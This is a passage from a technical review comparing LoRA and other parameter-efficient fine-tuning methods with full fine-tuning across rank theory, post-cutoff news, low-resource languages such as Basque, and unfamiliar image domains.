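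If r is below r\*, an error remains however much data the model is trained on. The error is proportional to the sum of the squared singular values the adapter leaves out. Such an error is expected if new knowledge needs more directions than the adapter has.

The theory takes r\* as given, and its error bound assumes that the adapter can reach the best solution. It therefore can't settle the dispute over pretraining shift, which is about whether unfamiliar data raise r\* beyond what an ordinary adapter can reach.

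Arunan also trained two small language models on sentence classification in three combinations of model and task. In all three, the loss on held-out data fell and then rose as the rank increased, and the rise was statistically significant in two. He cites Biderman and colleagues' results as matching this pattern, but their scores in code pretraining and instruction tuning kept improving up to rank 256, the highest they tried. If the theory applies to those runs at all, rank 256 was not yet too high.

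### Cutting a full update down to low rank

A more direct test is to fully fine-tune a model, keep only the largest singular components of its weight update, and measure how well it performs the task. If it still performs well, a low-rank solution exists for that task.

Low-rank approximation works very well for updates from reinforcement learning. Cai, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, reduced the update to each weight matrix to a single rank-one component and scaled it up to the original update's size. The resulting models averaged 99% of the fully trained models' scores on reasoning tests. That ratio overstates how much of the improvement survived, because it also counts problems the models could solve before training. Yet *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tunes a Sparse Subnetwork in Large Language Models* (2025)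 found that the strict rank of reinforcement learning updates is above 99% of the maximum. The rank of a full update can therefore be much higher than the task needs.

Reinforcement learning gives a model little new information, so this result may not carry over to new knowledge. Cai and colleagues found that updates from supervised training needed many more pieces. *Dense Supervision, Sparse Updates* (Yu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) narrowed down the reason by studying on-policy distillation, in which a model writes its own answers and a teacher model gives feedback on every token. Keeping only the strongest 1% of the pieces, scaled up in the same way, preserved the whole improvement in reasoning, but the same cut failed for a supervised update to the same starting model. *Learning to Foresee* (2026) found that 10% of the pieces preserved over 95% of reasoning performance after reinforcement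 learning or on-policy distillation.

Detailed feedback alone therefore doesn't make an update hard to shorten. Training on text from outside the model, which is where new knowledge has to come from, may do so. But the supervised updates also differed in other ways. In one matched pair of runs, the supervised update was 17 times as large as the distillation update and much less concentrated in its strongest direction.

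Supervised updates can still work after a less severe cut. Sun and Troitskii (2026), in *Shortcuts in the Tail*, fully fine-tuned three models on four text-classification tasks. Keeping between 5% and 20% of the pieces lowered accuracy by less than two points, although capturing 90% of the variance required 73% to 78% of them. Models with the shortened updates also relied less on misleading cues, such as mentions of a particular group when judging whether a comment was toxic. However, 5% of the pieces in a matrix 3,584 numbers wide is about 180 directions, well above a typical LoRA rank. The classification tasks also probably required little new knowledge.

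Small components of an update can also be essential. *Global Low-Rank, Local Full-Rank* (2026) reports on models trained to carry out an algorithm. Cutting their updates to rank 50 kept about 88% of the variance but reduced performance to chance. Performance began to recover only at ranks of 80 to 100.

Even if truncating an update hurts performance, the task may not need a high rank. Truncation finds the low-rank matrix closest to one particular update, while LoRA training can search for a different low-rank update that works for the same task. *PHLoRA* (2025), which uses truncation to turn fully fine-tuned models into LoRA adapters, has the same limitation, because the closest match in weights may not be the best adapter for the task.

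None of these experiments reduced the rank of an update learned from new facts or from billions of tokens of unfamiliar text. The mathematics checkpoints of Biderman and colleagues are public, so researchers could cut the full update to rank 256 without further training. If the reduced update still did much better than the rank-256 adapter, too low a rank couldn't explain the difference, and the cause would have to be how LoRA trains.

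## News from after the training cutoff

A model's knowledge starts to go out of date when its training data end, and training an adapter on recent text could update it with little compute. Öncel, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs*, compared LoRA with full fine-tuning for this purpose and found that LoRA at high ranks roughly matched it. The total gain was small, however, and much of it may not have been knowledge of particular events, so the result may not conflict with LoRA's shortfall on the code and mathematics corpora.

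### Six models and a test made from news

Öncel and colleagues continued pretraining six open models, with 1 to 8 billion weights, on text from FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages in English. They used only crawls from after each model's cutoff, which for most models meant March 2024 to June 2025. A strict quality filter left 6 billion tokens, and a looser one 40 billion.

They tested the models on Daily Oracle, a set of questions that Dai, Teehan and Ren (2024) introduced in *Are LLMs Prescient?* to measure forecasting. Every day, language models turn six news articles into yes-or-no and four-option multiple-choice questions, write the wrong answers, and filter out questions that are too obvious or that someone could have answered before the article appeared. One question asks for the starting price of the Google Pixel 8a phone as of May 2024. Models get around 90% right when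 the prompt includes the source article, so most of the questions are answerable.

Öncel and colleagues split the questions at each model's cutoff, which is August 2024 for Gemma-3-1B and December 2023 for the other five. About 25,000 questions fall before the December cutoff and 9,700 after it. They use the earlier questions to test whether a model keeps what it knew, and the later ones to test whether it learns anything new.

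The score is macro-F1, averaged over the two question types. For each possible answer, such as "yes", F1 combines the share of times the model is right when it gives that answer with the share of questions with that answer that it answers correctly. Macro-F1 is the average of these F1 scores over all the answers. A model that always answers "no" to an evenly balanced set of yes-or-no questions has an accuracy of 50% but a macro-F1 of 0.33.

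Macro-F1 can rise because a model divides its answers more evenly between yes and no, even if it knows little more than before. On yes-or-no questions from after the cutoff, full fine-tuning raised Gemma's macro-F1 from 0.49 to 0.60, but its accuracy only from 56% to 60%.

The table shows how full fine-tuning changed each model's score. The last column covers a separate set of questions drawn from pages published after the last training crawl.

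| Model | Pretraining tokens per weight | Before cutoff | After cutoff | After last training page |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-7B | 555 | +0.06 | +0.09 | +0.059 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1,870 | 0.00 | +0.02 | −0.007 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 2,000 | +0.04 | +0.07 | +0.028 |
| OLMo2-1B | 2,740 | +0.05 | +0.05 | +0.017 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 2,800 | +0.02 | +0.04 | +0.049 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 7,260 | −0.01 | −0.01 | +0.023 |

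The models' general ability hardly declined. Each model's average on 13 other tests stayed within 0.01 of its starting value, although the two OLMo2 models lost 6 to 7 points on a test of common sense.

### Answers gained and lost

Average accuracy can stay the same even when many answers change, so Öncel and colleagues also compared each model's answers before and after training. They measured acquisition, the share of questions that went from wrong to right, and forgetting, the share that went from right to wrong. On yes-or-no questions from after the cutoff, OLMo2-7B had 25.3% acquisition and 13.1% forgetting, so its accuracy rose by 12.2 points.

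Forgetting increased with learning across 191 measurements, which covered different models, learning rates, datasets and LoRA ranks. For each additional answer they learned, the models lost about 0.6 answers they had previously got right. LoRA runs followed the same pattern as full fine-tuning. Öncel and colleagues suggest that facts share directions in the weights, so storing one disturbs others.

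Guessing could produce much of this pattern. A model that guesses at a yes-or-no question both before and after training will go from wrong to right a quarter of the time, and from right to wrong another quarter. Any training that changes its guesses therefore raises both counts. This would explain why answers changed more often on yes-or-no questions. On questions about news from after the cutoff, Gemma went from right to wrong on 15.6% of the yes-or-no questions but only 1.5% of the multiple-choice ones. Acquisition is therefore a poor measure of how many facts a model learned, and the net change is more informative.

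### LoRA against full fine-tuning

Öncel and colleagues ran LoRA on two of the models, with adapters on both the attention and the feed-forward layers. These are the scores on questions from after the cutoff, following training on the 6-billion-token set:

| Training | Llama-3.2-3B | Gemma-3-1B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.484 | 0.46 |
| LoRA, rank 32 | – | 0.52 |
| LoRA, rank 128 | 0.525 | 0.545 |
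| LoRA, rank 256 | 0.534 | 0.535 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.540 | 0.52 |

On Llama-3.2-3B, LoRA achieved 73% of full fine-tuning's gain at rank 128 and 89% at rank 256. All versions of this model scored between 0.530 and 0.537 on questions from before the cutoff, so none showed a clear loss of older knowledge.

The remaining gaps are no larger than the variation between runs. When Öncel and colleagues repeated full fine-tuning, the after-cutoff score changed by 0.015 for Llama-3.2-3B and by 0.012 for OLMo2-1B. Rank 128 trailed full fine-tuning by 0.015 and rank 256 by 0.006. Their main results also put full fine-tuning of Llama-3.2-3B at about 0.525 rather than 0.540, a difference as large as the rank 128 gap. These results don't prove that the methods are equal, because a true shortfall of a quarter of the gain would fit them just as well.

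Gemma's scores are averages of rounded figures, and its small lead with LoRA could be luck. The results also depended on the learning rate. The LoRA results in the table used a rate of 0.0003, ten times the 0.00003 that suited full fine-tuning. Thinking Machines Lab found the same ratio. Doubling LoRA's rate to 0.0006 at rank 128 lowered the score to about 0.485, which removed most of the gain.

LoRA used less memory than full fine-tuning in these experiments but took about as long. The saving in multiplications that Thinking Machines Lab calculated evidently didn't make training faster here.

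### How much of the gain is new knowledge?

A model can improve on Daily Oracle without having read about the events it is asked about. Only about 1% of the questions came from articles in the 6-billion-token training set, although other pages in the set may have covered the same news. Questions drawn from pages published after the last training crawl are a stricter test, because no page in the training data could have reported those events. Five of the six models improved on these questions. The average gain was 0.028, compared with 0.043 on the ordinary after-cutoff questions.

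Recent background knowledge could account for this. A model trained on text about last year's phones can better guess the price of the next one. Training may also have made some models better at handling the question format. Both improvements are useful, but they require less of an adapter than storing thousands of separate events.

Full fine-tuning taught Llama-3.2-3B more than the format; the model also learned something about the recent period. Its score rose by only 0.002 on questions from 2020 to 2023, but by 0.027 for the first half of 2024, 0.049 for the second half and 0.084 for the first half of 2025. Better handling of the format should have helped with the old questions too. It's unclear how much of what the model learned was specific events and how much was general background.

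### Why LoRA kept up here

Adapter size relative to the dataset doesn't explain the difference from the earlier results. The rank-128 adapter on Llama-3.2-3B could hold about 6% of the training set, by Thinking Machines Lab's rough capacity estimate. The share was the same in Biderman and colleagues' longest rank-256 runs, where LoRA fell well behind in mathematics.

A more likely reason is that there was soon little left to gain. Öncel and colleagues tracked OLMo2-1B and Llama-3.1-8B during full fine-tuning, and both models' scores leveled off within the first third of training. Gemma did hardly better after seven passes over the smaller dataset than after one, and the 40-billion-token set made practically no difference for Gemma or Llama-3.1-8B. In mathematics, by contrast, full fine-tuning kept improving and its lead over LoRA grew. If full fine-tuning stops improving early, a slower method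 has time to catch up. Progress curves for LoRA and full fine-tuning on the same model would show whether this happened.

The multiple-choice format also helps LoRA. The model only has to give the right option a slightly higher probability than the others. A small update could be enough for that but too weak to make the model produce the answer to an open question.

Repeated web pages may also have made the task easier. Only 30% to 40% of the web addresses in these crawls were new, and the rest were revisits to pages that may have changed. Öncel and colleagues plausibly attribute the lack of forgetting to this repetition, which lets the model rehearse older material. Repetition is a weaker explanation for LoRA's success, because Llama-2's pretraining data probably also included some of the mathematical pages and code that Biderman and colleagues used. Training only on pages from new addresses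 would test this explanation.

Finally, the total gain is so small that a shortfall would be hard to detect. In mathematics, LoRA at rank 256 achieved only two fifths of the gain. The same share of the news gain on Llama-3.2-3B would have left it 0.034 behind, which is probably enough to notice. The two-thirds share it achieved in code would have left it only 0.019 behind, barely more than the difference between repeated runs. The news result therefore differs from the mathematics result but is compatible with the code result.

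### News questions without answer options

*When Large Multimodal Models Confront Evolving Knowledge* reports that LoRA did worse than full fine-tuning when models had to produce the answers themselves. It tested two 2023 models, LLaVA-v1.5 and Qwen-VL-Chat, on news and new Wikipedia entries from 2024 onward. The models trained on a picture and a summary of each item, then answered a question about it that came with a different picture.

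The table gives the results for the news items. A response counts as a match if it contains the correct answer anywhere. Word overlap also penalizes unnecessary words.

| Training | LLaVA, match | LLaVA, word overlap | Qwen, match | Qwen, word overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.4% | 12.0 | 7.8% | 12.7 |
| LoRA | 17.7% | 19.4 | 9.3% | 14.6 |
| Full fine-tuning | 21.4% | 16.3 | 13.4% | 18.2 |

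LoRA achieved about three quarters of full fine-tuning's match-score gain on LLaVA and about a quarter on Qwen. The LLaVA result is ambiguous because LoRA had the higher word overlap. Full fine-tuning may have produced longer responses, which have more chances to include the right answer. In one example, the fully fine-tuned model gave a long sentence when asked for a single word or phrase. On Qwen, full fine-tuning led on both measures, so LoRA's shortfall is clearer, though unsuitable training settings could still have caused it.

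Both methods were far worse than putting the relevant summary in the prompt, which let the models match the answer 57% and 50% of the time without further training.

The form of the training text is part of the problem, as it was with research papers. In *Comparing Knowledge Injection Methods for LLMs in a Low-Resource Regime*, Abonizio, Almeida and colleagues (2025) trained a Llama-2 model on 117 news articles from after its cutoff and asked it 468 open questions about them. Continued pretraining on the original articles improved its answers only modestly, while adding varied rewordings helped much more. A web crawl may cover a minor event only once, so even full fine-tuning on the crawl may leave the model able to recall little about that event.

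### Does long pretraining make a model harder to update?

Some models gained little from full fine-tuning too, so a small update can't be the only obstacle. Öncel and colleagues suggest that a model learns less if it has already had a lot of pretraining for its size. OLMo2-7B had the fewest pretraining tokens per weight and gained the most, while Llama-3.2-1B had the most tokens per weight and got slightly worse. But the correlation across the six models is −0.63, which isn't statistically significant, and Llama-3.1-8B doesn't fit the pattern.

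The models' starting scores explain the differences about as well. The three that gained most began with macro-F1 scores of 0.49 or 0.50 on yes-or-no questions about news from after the cutoff. The Llama models began between 0.53 and 0.63, so they had less room for easy improvement. Results for the Qwen3 family also count against the suggestion. Alibaba reports pretraining these models on about 36 trillion tokens, which is more than 20,000 per weight for Qwen3-1.7B. That model still gained 0.034, although Öncel and colleagues had to assume its cutoff date.

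Comparing versions of one model is more convincing because size and architecture stay the same. In *Knowledge Entropy Decay during Language Model Pretraining Hinders New Knowledge Acquisition*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024) took versions of two OLMo models, with 1 and 7 billion weights, from several points in pretraining. They trained each version further on medical abstracts mixed with ten copies each of 130 paragraphs about invented entities. Later versions learned less about the invented entities and forgot more of what they already knew. Versions from about halfway through pretraining had the best overall results.

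Kim and colleagues link this to the feed-forward layers, which build their output by combining many stored vectors. As pretraining went on, the models relied on a narrower set of these vectors, so new facts may overwrite vectors already in heavy use. When the researchers amplified the least active half in the final model, it learned more and forgot less, though it didn't do as well as the halfway version. This supports their explanation, but the learning rate may also have contributed, because it had fallen further in the later versions and restarting training at a high rate was a bigger jump for them.

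Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, removed that difference in experiments with small models by lowering the learning rate to zero at the end of every pretraining run. Random changes of the same size still did more damage to models with longer pretraining. In a larger test, OLMo-1B pretrained on 3 trillion tokens did 2% to 3% worse on some benchmarks after instruction tuning than the same model pretrained on 2.3 trillion. They saw no such decline in a 7-billion-weight OLMo model pretrained on up to 3 trillion tokens.

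Larger models may simply reach this point later. *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (2026) reports that models with 5 to 314 million weights eventually became worse at learning new data, and that larger ones lasted longer, but by less than their size would suggest. Pretraining settings also matter, along with the number of tokens. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026), 1-billion-weight models did better after fine-tuning if they were pretrained with stronger weight decay, which keeps weights small. The best model after pretraining was not always the best after fine-tuning.

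## Languages the model has barely seen

A news article reports new facts in a familiar language. Text in a new language is unfamiliar in form, but the model may already have learned much of its content from text in other languages. In Basque, for example, *etxe* means "house", *etxean* "in the house" and *etxetik* "from the house", and the same endings attach to thousands of other nouns. A model that already represents houses and movement away from a place only has to connect the Basque forms to those concepts.

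In the few direct comparisons, LoRA came close to full fine-tuning or beat it at predicting and writing text in a language the model had barely seen. But it left models little better at answering questions in that language, and sometimes worse.

### Tokens, embeddings and unfamiliar scripts

A model's tokenizer splits text into tokens, and its embedding table holds a vector for each token. Both reflect the pretraining languages. A tokenizer built mostly from English text breaks a Basque word into many short fragments that mean little by themselves, so the inner layers have to assemble the word. Some older tokenizers replace every character they don't cover with the same "unknown" symbol. Different words can then produce identical input, and no adapter in the inner layers can recover the difference.

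*UNKs Everywhere* (2020) shows how much the tokenizer matters when a language's script is new to the model. Parsers trained on Arabic had to identify which word each word in a sentence depends on. On Amharic, whose script was new to the model, multilingual BERT got 7.3% of these links right. Adding language adapters but keeping the old tokenizer raised this to 19.4%, and three versions with a new tokenizer and new embeddings reached 30% to 34%, though even those rarely identified the type of link correctly. On three unseen languages in familiar scripts, the new tokenizers gave no improvement over adapters with the old one.

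A model that generates text also needs an output layer, which scores every token. *Simple, Scalable Adaptation for Neural Machine Translation* (2019) argues that adding a language to a translation model would be extremely difficult without training the embeddings and output layer. Many methods therefore train both in full alongside the adapter, as *MaLA-500* (2024) does with LoRA.

In *Continually Adding New Languages to Multilingual Language Models*, Owodunni and Kumar (2025) put rank-8 adapters on 12 of the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B and also trained the embeddings and output layer. The adapters have about 8 million parameters. The embeddings and output layer have about 1.05 billion, which is 13% of the model and over 99% of the parameters trained. This is no longer a small update, so its success is weak evidence of what a low-rank update can do alone.

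### Language adapters in 2020

The early work used much smaller models. *MAD-X* (Pfeiffer, Vulić and colleagues, 2020) used XLM-R, a fill-in-the-blank model with 270 million parameters, pretrained on about 100 languages. Pfeiffer and colleagues trained one bottleneck adapter for each language on that language's Wikipedia, and a separate adapter for each task on labeled examples in one language. To move a task from English to Quechua, they swapped the English language adapter for the Quechua one and kept the task adapter. This works only if the language adapters bring both languages into a shared representation.

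Most of XLM-R's parameters are in its embedding table, so they left that alone and added a small reversible network after it. This network splits a token's vector into halves e₁ and e₂ and computes

o₁ = e₁ + F(e₂)

o₂ = e₂ + G(o₁)

where F and G are small trained networks. Anyone who has o₁ and o₂ can recover e₂ as o₂ − G(o₁), and then e₁ as o₁ − F(e₂). XLM-R uses the same table to read tokens and to predict them, so the same trained network can run forward at the input and backward at the output. It adds only about 0.3 million parameters.

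The main test was finding the names of people, places and organizations in 16 languages, half of them missing from pretraining. Over all pairs of training and test languages, the original model averaged an F1 score of 32.6. Fully fine-tuning it beforehand on plain text in the test language gave 35.2, and MAD-X gave 38.2. MAD-X's advantage over full fine-tuning was largest for the languages with the least data. Compared with full fine-tuning, a small update therefore did better on languages further from those in pretraining, the opposite of what the pretraining-shift explanation predicts. But the score for full fine-tuning comes from single runs, and a model can find many names without knowing much of the language.

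Training a separate adapter for each language is also hard to scale. *Efficient Test Time Adapter Ensembling for Low-resource Language Varieties* (2021) notes that the public collection of adapters covered only about 50 languages at the time, and that the method is not robust for regional varieties with little reliable data.

### BLOOM+1 and model size

In *BLOOM+1*, Yong, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2022) found that the better method depended on model size. They added eight languages, including Russian, Korean and Guarani, to the 46 that BLOOM had been pretrained on, using versions of the model with 560 million to 7.1 billion weights. They used 75 to 160 million tokens of new text for each language except Guarani, which had 1 million.

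Continued pretraining of all the weights gave the best results on the smallest model, but adapters did better on models with 3 billion or more weights. The tests covered only language understanding, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another. Yong and colleagues note that the small-model result agrees with *How to Adapt Your Pretrained Multilingual Model to 1600 Languages* (2021), whose results also favored continued pretraining for models of similar size. The ranking on small models isn't settled, though, because adapters matched or beat full fine-tuning on small multilingual models in *Small Models, Big Impact* (Gurgurov, Vykopal and colleagues, 2025).

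With continued pretraining, the larger BLOOM models learned to predict Russian text better than they did with adapters, yet they scored lower on the Russian tests. To investigate why, Yong and colleagues measured how often the English sentence closest to a Russian one in the model's internal representation was its translation. With adapters, accuracy rose with model size, but with continued pretraining, the smallest model did best and larger ones did much worse. The researchers suggest that a large model has room to store Russian without connecting it to what it learned in English.

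That would explain the test scores well, but the measurement favors adapters. The English representations came from the original model, but full fine-tuning may have moved the English and Russian representations together. Yong and colleagues also tuned the learning rate only on the two smallest models, so it may have been too high for fully fine-tuning the larger ones.

Yong and colleagues also trained adapters on a BLOOM model with random weights. It scored no better than chance, so the gains from adaptation depended on what the model had learned in pretraining. The reversible networks next to the embeddings helped with only three languages, probably because BLOOM's tokenizer can already represent any script as bytes.

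### LoRA against full fine-tuning on Basque

Few studies compare parameter-efficient methods with full fine-tuning on newer models, partly because full fine-tuning takes so much memory. For this reason, a Bashkir benchmark, *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of Large Language Models to a Low-Resource Agglutinative Language* (2026), omits full fine-tuning for generative models above 2.7 billion weights. *Soro* (2026) also had limited computing power, so it used LoRA at ranks 64 and 128 to teach Gemma 3 models Tajik from 1.9 billion tokens. *LLiMba* (2026) used full fine-tuning to teach a model Sardinian and LoRA only for the instruction tuning that followed. It based that choice on Biderman and colleagues' results from code and mathematics rather than on a test with Sardinian.

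The most informative comparison is in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models under Continued Pretraining for Language Adaptation* (Elhady, Agirre and Artetxe, 2025). It trained Llama-2-7B on 4.7 billion tokens of Basque for a little over two passes, without changing the vocabulary. The LoRA adapter had rank 512 and about 20% as many parameters as the model. Adapters on all the layers account for the full 20%, so the embeddings were probably frozen.

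In the table, perplexity measures how uncertain the model is about each token of Basque text, and lower is better. The Basque questions are multiple-choice, and guessing would score 25.6%. The pattern test needs no Basque. The model sees a few lists of numbers or letters, each followed by one item from the list, such as the largest, and has to continue the pattern.

| Training | Perplexity | Basque questions | Pattern test |
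|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.64 | 27.4% | 44.7% |
| LoRA, Basque only | 3.68 | 28.0% | 39.6% |
| Full fine-tuning, Basque only | 3.58 | 28.9% | 20.1% |
| Full fine-tuning, Basque and English | 3.35 | 34.1% | 43.4% |

LoRA achieved over 98% of the reduction in log loss that full fine-tuning achieved on the same text. Neither method's lower loss led to better scores on the questions. For full fine-tuning, the cause seems to be damage in the first few steps. The pattern score fell almost to zero and only partly recovered, while the weights moved much further than in the run that included English. Elhady and colleagues found that adding English during only the first tenth of training prevented this damage, and the model's final score on the questions was 35.1%.

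LoRA's failure needs another explanation, since the model kept most of its ability to follow patterns. Elhady and colleagues suggest that LoRA constrained the weights too much to learn the language properly, but the LoRA model's perplexity makes that hard to accept as a complete explanation. In the successful run, accuracy on the questions rose by 8 points between steps 2,000 and 4,000, so LoRA may not have reached that stage. The researchers also didn't run LoRA with English in the mix, which is the most important comparison here.

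Including English in the training text does help other small modules. *Neutral Residues* (Signe Talla, Grave and Jégou, 2024) used adapters to teach French to an English model. Making English 10% of the training text prevented more than half of the damage to the model's English, and the error on French rose only from 0.810 to 0.812.

### Writing improves while reading gets worse

In *Sparse Subnetwork Enhancement for Underrepresented Languages in Large Language Models*, Gurgurov, Bäumel and colleagues (2025) tested generation as well as understanding. They trained Llama-3.1-8B separately on 12 languages, including Maltese, Welsh and Nepali, with up to 100 million tokens each. They applied LoRA at rank 62 to the feed-forward layers only, so the embeddings stayed frozen, and used a learning rate ten times that of full fine-tuning. The last column shows their own method, which finds the feed-forward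 neurons that respond mainly to a given language and trains only the weights attached to them, under 1% of the model.

| Average over 12 languages | Original | Full | LoRA | Language neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translating from English (BLEU) | 11.6 | 9.3 | 15.6 | 16.6 |
| Translating into English (BLEU) | 28.8 | 11.4 | 28.0 | 31.4 |
| Reading comprehension | 66.5% | 21.2% | 56.6% | 66.8% |
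| Topic classification | 40.9% | 11.2% | 33.4% | 44.9% |
| General tests | 63.1% | 25.5% | 56.1% | 63.0% |

BLEU measures overlap with a reference translation. LoRA made the model clearly better at writing the languages but lowered its reading comprehension score by 10 points. Its score for translation into English, which depends on understanding the source, fell slightly on this test set and rose by 3 points on another.

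Full fine-tuning collapsed, so its scores are a poor benchmark for LoRA. It scored below chance on four-option reading comprehension questions and presumably often failed to give a valid answer. Yet it sometimes predicted text in the new language better than the other methods did. This looks like the same failure as in the Basque-only run, and mixing in English might well have prevented the collapse.

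The results for single neurons suggest that the choice of weights matters more than their number. Training even randomly chosen neurons worked slightly better than LoRA on every test in the table, with a similar number of trained parameters.

In *MoE-LoRA Methods for Multilingual Adaptation* (2026), Srivastava, Dag and colleagues saw the same split between text prediction and reading comprehension on a larger scale. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on 96 or 200 languages at once, using ordinary LoRA and variants that route each token among several small adapters. Prediction of reference translations improved in 13 of 14 runs, though only by 0.4% to 1.4%. Reading comprehension got worse in all 14, typically by 1.4 to 3.4 points. They didn't test full fine-tuning, so the cause could be plain-text training in general rather than LoRA.

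In their preliminary runs on ten languages, rank 2 also did best among ranks from 2 to 64. But all the runs used the same learning rate, and they trained for the same amount of time, so the faster low-rank runs processed more text. The result therefore doesn't show that a new language needs only two directions per matrix.

### Facts that only the new language records

Some knowledge, such as the history of a Basque village or the rules of a local sport, exists only in the new language. Learning it is separate from learning to read and write Basque, but most tests measure both together.

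In Elhady and colleagues' experiments, full fine-tuning on Basque and English text raised accuracy on Basque trivia from 29.5% to 44.5%, but on Basque reading comprehension only from 27.3% to 28.1%. The model may have learned facts from the Basque corpus, or it may have already known many of the answers from English and become able to use them in Basque. Asking the tuned model in English about facts found only in Basque text would help distinguish these explanations, because the model couldn't have already learned those facts from English. None of these studies compares LoRA and full fine-tuning in this way.

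Either method is likely to have more trouble with local facts than with grammar. A grammatical ending appears millions of times in a corpus of this size, while a fact about one village may appear once or twice. The earlier experiments with invented biographies and news articles suggest that one or two appearances are far too few for reliable recall, however many parameters the update has.

### Does LoRA fall further behind in more distant languages?

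Languages that the model handles less well often gain more from adaptation. Srivastava and colleagues found this pattern on all four of their tests, though it was weak on one. With Gurgurov and colleagues' neuron method, Maltese and Estonian gained over 8 points on average, while Lithuanian and Slovak hardly gained. Weak languages have more room for improvement, however. These figures also compare the tuned model with the original one, and full fine-tuning might have produced larger gains.

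Basque is the best available test because Llama 2 was very poor at it. LoRA almost matched full fine-tuning at predicting Basque text, but the adapter was unusually large, with about eight times as many parameters per token of training text as the rank-256 adapters that fell behind in mathematics. A lower-rank adapter might have fallen behind on Basque too.

Owodunni and Kumar taught Llama-3.1-8B Galician, Swahili and Urdu, using about 1.2 billion tokens of each. Full fine-tuning caused the most forgetting of the original languages, and LoRA caused less. They conclude that a model can learn a language unrelated to those it knows, as long as it covers the script. Yong and colleagues found that even an unfamiliar script made little difference with BLOOM. Owodunni and Kumar's three languages are too few to settle this, and the amount of text may have differed between them, since the same number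 of tokens holds fewer words of Urdu than of Galician if the tokenizer breaks Urdu words into more pieces.

When adaptation fails for lack of data, the failure can also be mistaken for a limit of the method. Yong and colleagues estimate that adapting BLOOM to a new language takes around 100 million tokens. With much less Russian or Turkish text, the model did worse on some tests than before adaptation. Adapting to Guarani with 1 million tokens helped only the larger models.

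Finally, a language described as "unseen" may still appear in the pretraining data. In *Language Contamination Helps Explain the Cross-lingual Capabilities of English Pretrained Models*, Blevins and Zettlemoyer (2022) found that supposedly English corpora contain hundreds of millions of tokens in other languages, and that models do better in a language the more of it they saw. Meta reports that Basque made up less than 0.005% of Llama 2's pretraining data. Out of 2 trillion tokens, that could still be almost 100 million, about as much as Yong and colleagues used to teach BLOOM a new language. As with code and mathematics, the untuned model's prediction error would be a better guide to how far a language is from the pretraining data. For languages, this error should be measured per byte of text rather than per token, because a tokenizer that cuts words into many pieces makes each piece easier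 to predict.

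## Images unlike the pretraining images

Distance from the pretraining data is often easier to judge for images than for text. A sketch is clearly further from a collection of photographs than another photograph is, but it's hard to say whether Basque or Python code is further from Llama 2's pretraining data. Researchers can therefore increase pretraining shift in rough steps, from bird photographs to handwritten characters to satellite images that record light people can't see. Small updates don't perform steadily worse along these steps, as they would if distance alone determined how large an update a model needs. A tiny update is sometimes enough for very unfamiliar images, while a larger one falls short on ordinary photographs of food.

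Most of this work uses vision transformers, which cut an image into small squares and convert each one to a vector, as a language model does with tokens. Attention and feed-forward layers then process the vectors, and a classifier turns the result into a label.

### A few examples per class

In *Strong Baselines for Parameter Efficient Few-Shot Fine-tuning*, Basu, Massiceti and colleagues (2023) compared full fine-tuning with nine parameter-efficient methods on Meta-Dataset, a collection of varied image sets. Each task had only a few labelled examples of each new class. They ran 600 tasks per image set, trained for 40 steps on each task, and chose the learning rate from four values.

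The table gives the percent accuracy of a small vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. LoRA trained rank-8 updates to the attention layers. Deep prompt tuning trained eight extra input vectors at every layer. Bias tuning trained only the constants that layers add to their outputs, and normalization tuning trained only the numbers that rescale and shift each feature between layers.

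| Images | Full | LoRA | Deep prompts | Biases | Normalization | Bottleneck adapters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers | 94.2 | 94.8 | 96.2 | 95.1 | 96.9 | 94.6 |
| Birds | 85.4 | 85.8 | 86.1 | 85.6 | 87.5 | 84.8 |
| Everyday objects | 61.5 | 62.1 | 62.8 | 63.4 | 64.2 | 55.8 |
| Fungi | 54.7 | 59.8 | 58.2 | 58.9 | 59.9 | 55.9 |
| Textures | 86.9 | 86.8 | 85.3 | 84.7 | 84.4 | 83.8 |
| Aircraft | 75.4 | 80.8 | 73.3 | 77.5 | 75.3 | 60.0 |
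| Sketches (Quickdraw) | 73.6 | 72.7 | 73.2 | 74.3 | 74.7 | 60.5 |
| Traffic signs | 87.3 | 88.1 | 85.6 | 90.4 | 91.2 | 52.2 |
| Handwritten characters (Omniglot) | 78.7 | 80.8 | 77.0 | 80.4 | 77.9 | 54.7 |

Among the seven existing methods, deep prompt tuning did best on flowers, tied for best on birds and came second on everyday objects, all of which resemble the images in ImageNet. But it trailed bias tuning by 4.8 points on traffic signs and LoRA by 3.8 points on handwritten characters. This fits the idea that a trained prompt can use only computations the frozen model already performs.

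The pattern isn't consistent, though. On sketches, prompts were only 1.1 points behind the best older method and slightly ahead of LoRA. They fell furthest behind on aircraft, which are ordinary photographs, where they trailed LoRA by 7.5 points. Telling aircraft models apart depends on small details, which may require more new features than an unusual drawing style does.

I doubt that the very poor results of bottleneck adapters on traffic signs reflect a limit on what they can learn. Ladder tuning, which attaches a small side network instead, got exactly the same score as the adapters on eight of the nine image sets. Two different designs are unlikely to agree so closely unless neither changed the model much in 40 training steps. Those scores probably show roughly how well the pretrained features work without tuning.

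Normalization tuning is the most interesting case. It trained about 18,600 numbers, or 0.08% of the model, and beat full fine-tuning on traffic signs by 3.9 points. For a vector a with mean μ and standard deviation σ, a normalization layer computes

γ ⊙ (a − μ)/σ + β

where ⊙ multiplies matching entries, and training changes only γ and β. This update is tiny, but it isn't low-rank. If the next layer multiplies by a matrix W, rescaling the features has the same effect as replacing W with W(I + D), where D has nonzero entries only on its diagonal. In a model 384 features wide, the change WD can have rank 384 even though only 384 numbers determine it.

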